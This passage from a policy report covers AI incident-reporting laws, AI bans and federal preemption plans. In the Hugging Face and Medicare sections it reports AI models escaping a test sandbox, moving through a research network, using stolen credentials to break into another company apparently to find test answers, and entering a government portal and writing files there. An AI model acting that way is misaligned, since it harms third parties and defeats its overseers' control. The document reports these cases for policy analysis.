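The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It can be any of four events:

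- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

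Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed, and they do not have to report it if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with the model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, however powerful the model was.

California's SB 1047 and the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 would have required reports of stolen weights, failed safety controls and models that acted without a user's request, even if no harm had occurred, provided the event showed an increased risk of severe harm. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul's amendments to the RAISE Act replaced its broader definition with California's newer one but kept the 72-hour deadline. The House draft would again drop the requirement of actual harm, but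 it also leaves out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

An incident report can be very short under the California statute. As Counsel Stack reproduces it, the statute requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Officials who receive such a report will know that something went wrong, but they may not know why.

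Large developers also have to send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In Illinois, these are normally due every three months. A summary could alert officials to a near miss that does not qualify as an incident. But Arnold and Llerena warn that tying reports to risk assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments when there are no minimum requirements for them.

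### Europe's two duties

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

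The EU's definition of a serious incident covers much more than the American laws do. A hiring tool that illegally screens out disabled applicants could cause a serious incident even though nobody is injured.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

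The AI Omnibus did not change the triggers or deadlines in either article, but it delayed the practical effect of Article 73. As amended, Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates, postpones only the high-risk rules in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems are among those postponed. In practice, the duty begins on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

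Some systems will be exempt from the reporting duty for longer, because the exemption for older systems covers nearly the whole Act, including Article 73. For example, a provider might first sell a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 and discover in 2029 that the tool has been rejecting disabled applicants. Article 73 would not require the provider to tell anyone unless it had significantly changed the tool's design since the high-risk rules began.

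Article 55 is in effect and enforceable, so developers of the most capable models must report incidents, although older models have until August 2027 to comply. No one has to report under Article 73 yet.

Under the omnibus, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises will report incidents to that office instead of a national authority. The office must pass the information on promptly.

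### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The oldest American duty to report AI incidents dates from June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. These systems can do all of the driving at least some of the time. The order also covers cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

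NHTSA kept the order after President Trump returned to office, despite rumors of repeal that Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* calls "greatly exaggerated". The agency's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, made the duty lighter.

| Point | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days, with updates only for important new facts |
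| Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a car | Any crash that involves one | Only crashes in which a vehicle strikes one |
| Crashes that only require a tow truck | Both kinds of system | Only automated driving systems |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | All, in monthly reports | Only those with property damage that meets certain conditions, such as a likely cost above $1,000 |
| Months without a reportable crash | A report saying so | Nothing |
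| Crashes that involve several companies | Each company reports | One report is usually enough |

Companies must still report any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital for treatment or an air bag deployment. NHTSA still publishes most of the information, though companies can ask it to withhold a few items, including the written account of the crash. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

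NHTSA's 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the longer deadline on the grounds that companies had needed staff on call at weekends and on holidays, yet the agency often took several days to follow up on a report. Companies also tended to contact NHTSA directly after a noteworthy crash. This argument is convincing, because NHTSA was not using the faster reporting it gave up. The change for driver assistance is a bigger loss. If a car using it is towed away after hitting a barrier, but no air bag goes off and nobody goes to hospital, NHTSA may never hear about it.

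The duty to report incidents to NHTSA has survived in a narrower form. In March 2026 the agency asked for comments on whether to keep collecting the reports. Most of the 14 comments it received supported a three-year extension, and it kept the order as it was. In a May 2026 notice, it asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of reports. The order itself expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment. According to Mondaq, the agency had earlier planned to propose a permanent rule, but in May 2026 it was still relying on the order.

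NHTSA could have withdrawn its order in much the same way as the health department abolished its model cards under the same president. One difference is that NHTSA uses the reports it collects and calls them a primary source of information about possible safety defects, whereas the health department argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment with the usual safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, moved through OpenAI's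 research network to a machine with internet access, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to the test.

Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception trigger could have applied under California's law. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Their reading fits the words of the statute better, but they still doubt that the law required a report. The public does not know whether the models hid what they were doing, and an attack with limited damage may not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

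There is a reasonable case that the hack met the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The models did both, though on a far smaller scale than the law was written to address. The state found that the hack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. That is true, but in most such incidents the AI company is the victim, whereas here its models carried out the attack.

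European law might have required a report. The event fits well into the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. However, the AI Act exempts testing models before they reach the market, and one of the models was unreleased. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies once a test has reached another company's servers.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had allowed in. Those investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. A legal duty to report, backed by investigative powers, would have allowed an investigation whose terms the company did not set.

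### The Medicare portal

The second case took longer to come out. In June 2026 an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The company says the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September. Both say there is no evidence that it reached patient records.

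Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government may have caused some of the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) found evidence in officials' emails and texts of delays in Canberra.

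The case for a mandatory report is weaker here than for Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and no public information suggests that the model deceived OpenAI. In Europe, Article 73 did not yet apply in practice, and Article 55 would have required a report only if the breach was serious.

Even if a law had covered the breach, Australia would probably not have been told. California's reports go to the state government, and Europe's go to the AI Office in Brussels. None of the three state laws requires a developer to warn the organisation whose computers its model has entered. Data breach laws may require this, but mostly when personal information is involved. To close the 84-day gap, the law would have needed to cover more kinds of incident and require developers to notify the victim; a shorter deadline would not have closed it.

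### Did the cases change any bill?

The Hugging Face case prompted proposals in Congress within days. Reuters (2026) reported on 23 July that members had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Neither proposal is mainly about reporting incidents. The revised FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, addresses reporting more directly by covering near misses.

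In California, OpenAI asked for a stronger law, as Fortune (2026) reported on 25 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, and that none of these incidents triggered SB 53. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, which left little time to act on the request that year. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, according to Pho.

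None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The cases have changed the debate, and even a company covered by the duty now wants it expanded, but the conditions that trigger a report have not changed.

### Do these duties last because they rarely apply?

Reporting duties may survive because they cost companies almost nothing. The state laws fit this explanation well. A developer can go years without a reportable incident, so it has little reason to spend money fighting the duty. The only known escapes that tested California's reporting trigger did not meet it. New York narrowed its trigger before its law was signed, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not yet bind anyone.

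NHTSA's crash-reporting order is the main evidence to the contrary, because companies must file reports under it often. The agency expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies.

| Type of report | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance, within five days | 3,704 |
| Automated driving, within five days | 2,810 |
| Automated driving, monthly | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier reports | 445 |

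These estimates count reports rather than crashes, and several companies may report the same crash, according to NHTSA's crash data page. Even so, the estimates indicate that the duty applies thousands of times a year, and it has outlasted a change of government. A reporting duty can therefore last without a narrow trigger.

But the order is also cheap to comply with. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the industry spends 19,208 hours a year on them, down from 31,319 under the previous version. At its estimate of labour costs, that comes to about $2.4 million for the whole industry, or some $250 per report. The order's triggers, such as an air bag going off, are also easy to apply. Deciding whether a model "deceived" its developer can take weeks of investigation, and Arnold and Llerena object that the states require a report only after that question is answered. They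 would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, with a simple notice first and the details later.

There is no comparable count for frontier models. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first yearly summary on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none as filed so far. The AI Office does not appear to have published a figure for Article 55 either. A first total of zero from California would be hard to interpret, because the state has already decided that a model can break out of its developer's network and hack another company without the incident being counted.

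## Have prohibitions survived?

The AI Omnibus kept all eight of the AI Act's original prohibitions and added two. In the United States, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the people shown, and Texas banned several deliberate misuses of AI. The prohibition that failed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. California's governor vetoed one version, and New York replaced the law containing another about three months after enacting it.

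### The eight original bans

Most of the AI Act tells companies how to build or use a system. Article 5 lists practices that are illegal however carefully a company carries them out. The first eight have applied since February 2025, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. They are:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
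- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras
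- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

Article 5 is sometimes stricter than the disclosure rules in Article 50. For example, a shop may use AI to infer its customers' emotions if it tells them, but it may not do this to its cashiers even if it tells them.

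The omnibus did not change the wording of any of the eight prohibitions in Article 5. This is weak evidence that they are durable, because the Commission had not proposed changing the article and nobody in the negotiations had to defend it.

### The two new bans

The first new ban covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The maximum fine for failing to mark AI output is less than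 half that.

An image is "realistic" if the person in it looks real, even if the scene does not. A lifelike nude of a real colleague standing on the moon therefore counts, but a cartoon of her does not. Manipulation includes making an existing intimate photo more revealing, but not brightening it.

Almost any image generator could produce such material with enough effort, so the law uses one test for providers and another for deployers to separate nudification apps from ordinary software.

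A provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market if the system's intended purpose is to produce the material. The provider also breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

If users of a general photo editor can repeatedly make a stranger appear undressed by asking for "a transparent swimsuit", the result is foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider needs safeguards. The European Union suggests removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A single image that gets past a good filter should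 therefore not put the provider in breach, but ignoring reports of a way around the filter could.

The prohibition is harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The corrections the law expects therefore depend on how the developer released the system. If someone retrains such a model to undress people and then distributes it, the original developer can argue that this took significant modification. The person distributing the new version cannot use that argument, because undressing people is now the model's purpose.

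A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency does not break the law by designing posters with an image generator that has weak safeguards, or by accidentally producing an intimate image.

The deployer test leaves a large gap because private users are not deployers. A teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home falls outside the ban and can be addressed only under criminal law, though the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the app.

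The law also lets police generate abuse material for an investigation where national law allows it, and lets testers do so to check whether a system complies. Without the exception for testers, a developer could not safely find out whether its filters worked.

### Who added the bans

The bans covering intimate images and child sexual abuse material were both proposed before the final talks began. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which sets the texts side by side, shows that the Commission had proposed neither ban, Parliament had proposed only the one on intimate images, and the Council had proposed both. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also expressly attributes the ban on child sexual abuse material to the Council. Mondaq, however, reports that both negotiating positions of March 2026 covered both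 kinds of material.

| Point | Parliament, March 2026 | Council, March 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate material | Images and video | Images, video and audio | Images, video and audio |
| Child sexual abuse material | No ban | Banned | Banned |
| Consent | The person's consent | Specific, informed and explicit consent | Specific, informed and explicit consent |
| Systems not made for the purpose | Exempt if safety measures are effective | Exempt if effective measures reliably prevent the material | Exempt if measures are reasonable and adequate |
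| Use of a system | No express test of purpose | No express test of purpose | Banned only if the purpose is to make the material |

The final text follows the Council on what the bans cover but requires less of providers than either institution had wanted. It requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards instead of "effective" ones, so a safeguard can sometimes fail and still comply. The negotiators also dropped the Council's phrase "capable of generating", which would have covered almost every image model without a separate definition to narrow it.

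Spain proposed the idea in the Council of the European Union. France backed it, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports that Germany and Slovakia did too. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported it in written comments in February, though Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland did not defend the apps, but it did not want new prohibitions in the omnibus because they could slow its adoption and leave companies less notice before August.

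Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). In June it approved the final law by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*). Both votes were on the whole package, including the delays, so neither measures support for the bans.

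### The part Grok played

Between the Commission's proposal in November 2025 and Spain's in February, a scandal broke out over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network, X. Around the new year, according to Techdirt, users found that Grok would generate pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down on request. Musk at first joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, but later said that people who misused the tool would "suffer consequences".

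The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes the ban to a scandal, angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of Parliament. Briefly's digest of the article adds an estimate by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics that the tool generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone. A Commission spokesperson called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

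Existing laws mostly target whoever makes or shares an image. The new bans also cover the company that supplies the tool. They are a fairly direct response to Musk's statement, since they make the provider, as well as the user, responsible for foreseeable misuse.

The timing makes it likely that the Grok scandal put the ban on the agenda, although the law does not name Grok and refers more generally to the spread of "nudification" applications, which existed well before the scandal. The simplification campaign's omnibus also helped, because it gave the Council and Parliament an open bill on the AI Act to amend. Without it, they would have had to wait for the Commission to propose one.

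Many of the images that started the dispute would still fall outside the new ban on intimate material. The ban covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are hidden. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture, however humiliating the picture is for the woman in it.

Companies also have to comply before they have final guidance. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Lawmakers treated missing standards and guidance as a reason to delay the rules for high-risk systems by at least a year, but they gave providers of image generators about four months. The difference is partly technical, since blocking nude images of real people is a narrower task than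 proving that a hiring tool is fair, but it also shows that lawmakers thought this harm was much more urgent.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed the Take It Down Act before the Grok scandal, by 409 votes to 2 in the House and unanimously in the Senate, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, by the law firm Wiley, calls it a priority of the administration, with strong backing from Melania Trump. The same administration had revoked Biden's order on AI four months before the signing.

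Since 19 May 2026, the act's second part has required platforms to give people a way to request removal of such images, and to remove them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). The FTC enforces this part, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088 (FTC, 2026).

Civil liberties groups objected to the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that a 48-hour limit would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking it, and that people could misuse the process to silence critics. The risk is real, because platforms face a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but none for taking down a legal one. But a slow check can defeat the purpose of removal for victims, because others will have copied the image by the time the check ends.

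Enforcement of the Take It Down Act has so far consisted mainly of warnings. The FTC's chairman wrote to more than a dozen companies before the deadline, including Meta, TikTok and X, according to FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). The agency then opened a complaints site and sent more warning letters, as Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports. In September it was still explaining how to report a platform that had not responded (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). It does not appear to have announced a lawsuit under the act by early December.

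The Take It Down Act applies to publication, so if a man uses an app to undress a photo of his neighbour and keeps the result on his phone, neither he nor the app's maker has broken it. In Europe, the maker may have broken the AI Act, whose ban applies to the tool.

Minnesota has also tried to ban the tools, and xAI sued to block the law in July 2026, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks nudification apps are harmful and that people should shun them, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail under the First Amendment. The lawsuit shows that even a ban on a widely condemned practice can be vulnerable if legislators draft it too broadly. The European law's exceptions for consent, cartoons and reasonable safeguards address that objection, but European courts have not yet tested the law either.

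### Texas bans bad intent

Texas's HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits several uses of AI, but nearly all the prohibitions depend on what the developer or user intended. Nobody may develop or deploy a system intended to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The law also bans developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. It bans developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. State agencies may not use AI for social scoring.

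Because of the word "sole", the Texas rule would cover an app that does nothing except undress people, but probably not a general image generator that does so whenever a user asks, such as Grok's, because its developer made it for many other purposes. The European test would cover Grok's tool if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever xAI had intended.

A ban that depends on intent also costs honest companies little, because they don't have to test anything to comply. That helps explain why these bans stayed in the Texas bill after its sponsor dropped the duties to assess risk. But intent is hard to prove. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must give a company 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

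### Chatbots and children

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California decided on two bills about companion chatbots and signed one of them, SB 243. The law requires operators to provide notices. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The bill Newsom vetoed, AB 1064, went much further. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Newsom said he shared its aim but that such broad limits might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

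His concern had some basis. Developers can reduce the chance that a language model will say something dangerous, but they can rarely show that it can't. Supporters could reply that if a company can't rule out its chatbot encouraging a 13-year-old's suicide, it should not offer the chatbot to 13-year-olds. SB 243 leaves the product on the market and regulates how the operator handles the danger.

### What the release bars said

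SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill applied the same kind of rule to the most capable models. SB 1047 prohibited developers from making a covered model available to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 1047 also prohibited developers from using such a model themselves, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

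New York's shorter version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing serious crimes with little human involvement.

Newsom vetoed California's prohibition on 29 September 2024. New York's prohibition became law on paper because it was still in the text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. Nobody enforced it before the agreed amendment removed it by replacing that text on 27 March 2026.

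### The arguments about release

Opponents said that the prohibitions required developers to predict risks that nobody could measure. A test can show that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, but not how many users will want that advice, whether they will have a laboratory, or what they could have learned without the model. A company would find out whether its risk had been "unreasonable" only when a court decided, possibly after a disaster.

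The prohibitions also worried people who publish models for anyone to download. SB 1047 covered modified copies of a model as well as the original, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would hold back open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. It did not address whether the state should ever stop a release.

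In July 2024, Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused, rather than police their precautions beforehand. Legislators partly met this request by limiting penalties where no harm had occurred.

Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill required little. Courts already decide in negligence cases whether someone took an unreasonable risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below agreed thresholds. The bill's ban would have made a similar promise legally binding. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so liability after a catastrophe may come too late to help anyone.

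The strongest objection is that danger is hard to measure in advance, but this proves less than opponents wanted. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos shows that a developer can sometimes judge the danger in advance. But Anthropic was judging its own product by its own standard, and a legal prohibition needs a standard that a court could apply to a developer that disagrees.

California's SB 53 keeps part of the prohibition. If a large developer's safety plan promises to withhold any model above a certain danger level, the developer breaks the law by releasing such a model. But it can change the plan if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

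### New powers to stop a model

Members of Congress revived the idea of blocking models in 2026, when they proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face break-in. The Act would have federal officials decide whether to halt a particular model, whereas a release bar requires developers to judge their own. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had combined the two approaches in a September 2025 bill that would forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

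In the EU, the Commission can already restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, and the omnibus did not change that power. It has a practical advantage over a ban on release because the Commission must point to evidence about a specific model, which the developer can contest. Its weakness is that the evidence may emerge only after the model is released.

### Recognised abuses and forecast harms

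The successful bans mostly concern abuses that people already recognised. By January 2026 anyone could see what nudification tools did, victims could describe the harm, and few respectable companies wanted to defend selling them. The release bars were meant to prevent a catastrophe that no model had yet caused, so legislators had to weigh a predicted harm against products that millions of people wanted and some of the world's richest companies sold.

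The distinction is not exact. AI social scoring was feared but not common in Europe when the EU banned it, and the ban has lasted. But the ban covers a use, and companies can still sell the underlying technology for other purposes. The new European test for providers also involves a forecast, because it depends on what misuse is "reasonably foreseeable". But a regulator can check this in an afternoon by typing requests into the system, and a provider can avoid the ban by installing decent safeguards. AB 1064 and the release bars offered no comparably clear way to comply.

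The bans that passed may instead have succeeded because they would cost large companies little. They would close down a few disreputable apps and make other companies improve their filters, while a release bar could stop a leading developer from selling its main product. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a ban on a recognised abuse that was also a major source of income for large companies, but none of the bans adopted since 2025 clearly qualifies.

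A predicted danger can also become real. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the danger of a model escaping its developer's control and attacking another company's computers was hypothetical, but this happened on a small scale in July 2026.

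## Which state AI rules would a federal override spare?

Congress could override most of the state duties described so far with a single statute. Since mid-2025, its members and the White House have produced plans to do so, most of which list state rules that would stay in force. These lists are evidence of which rules are likely to last, because they show what even opponents of state regulation would leave alone. But some exemptions exist mainly to win votes, and sponsors can drop them later.

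Plans for a federal override repeatedly exempt state rules that protect children and rules on how states use AI themselves. The main plans did not exempt state duties on developers of frontier models until November 2026, when a sponsor of the leading House bill proposed to let stricter state laws stand.

| Plan | State rules it would override | State rules it would spare | Outcome by early December 2026 |
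|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, mid-2025 | Nearly all regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, for ten years | Laws that make it easier to use AI | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | Enforcement of state AI laws | No agreed list | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | None directly, but it calls for a federal law to do so | Child safety, data centres, state procurement | Agencies carried out part of it |
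| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that place "undue burdens" on AI, including developer liability | The order's three subjects, if it followed the order | No statute |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | General laws, and rules on deployment and use | The FRONTIER Act took over its core |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement | In committee |
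| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Unknown | Still under negotiation when reported |
| Trahan's revision, 19 November 2026 | State laws weaker than the federal one | Stronger state laws | Proposal only |

### Two attempts at a blanket ban

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A law that allowed driverless buses on the road could have stayed in force, but Colorado's 2024 act would have been unenforceable. The moratorium offered no federal safety duties in exchange. Its supporters cut its length from ten years to five, and a late compromise added an exemption for child safety laws, but the deal collapsed before the vote. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal.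 The tally therefore overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle.

In November 2025, Republican leaders were again circulating language to block state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but they gave up in early December. No agreed text came to a vote, so this attempt shows little about which duties they would have spared.

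### What the December order achieved

President Trump then acted alone, ordering officials on 11 December 2025 to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. The draft was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, or the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limited only the legislative proposal and did not stop the Justice Department from challenging state laws on those subjects in court.

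The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and the department did so on 9 January 2026. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* predicted slow progress, because the Commerce Department would first have to identify and refer a law, and the Justice Department would then have to sue and persuade a judge. But the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado before Commerce had published any list of laws.

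In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, calls the suspension of Colorado's law the task force's first win. That is generous, because the state had agreed to the pause (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*) and no judge had ruled on the law's validity. Jung also sees the strategy as limited, because lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and, in Colorado, the department relied on a private company to sue first.

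The department next supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, according to an August report (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This was surprising because Trump had signed a law against publishing such images. On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The ruling does not settle whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

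xAI's lawsuit in California came closer to a ruling on the merits. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a state law that makes generative AI companies publish a summary of their training data, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional (Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have struck down a state AI law or ruled that existing federal law overrides one.

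The FTC has tried to supply such a theory. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the December order suggested that a state rule against algorithmic discrimination could force a developer to do so by altering truthful output. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC asked on 1 July for comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In May, Colorado had already repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

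The threat to withhold funding had more effect, although the government had not carried it out. The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money not needed to build networks. The Commerce Department was due to list those laws by March but had still not done so by late June, according to Jung. Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI legislation anyway. The White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah directly, according to MultiState. But in June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

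### The White House turns to Congress

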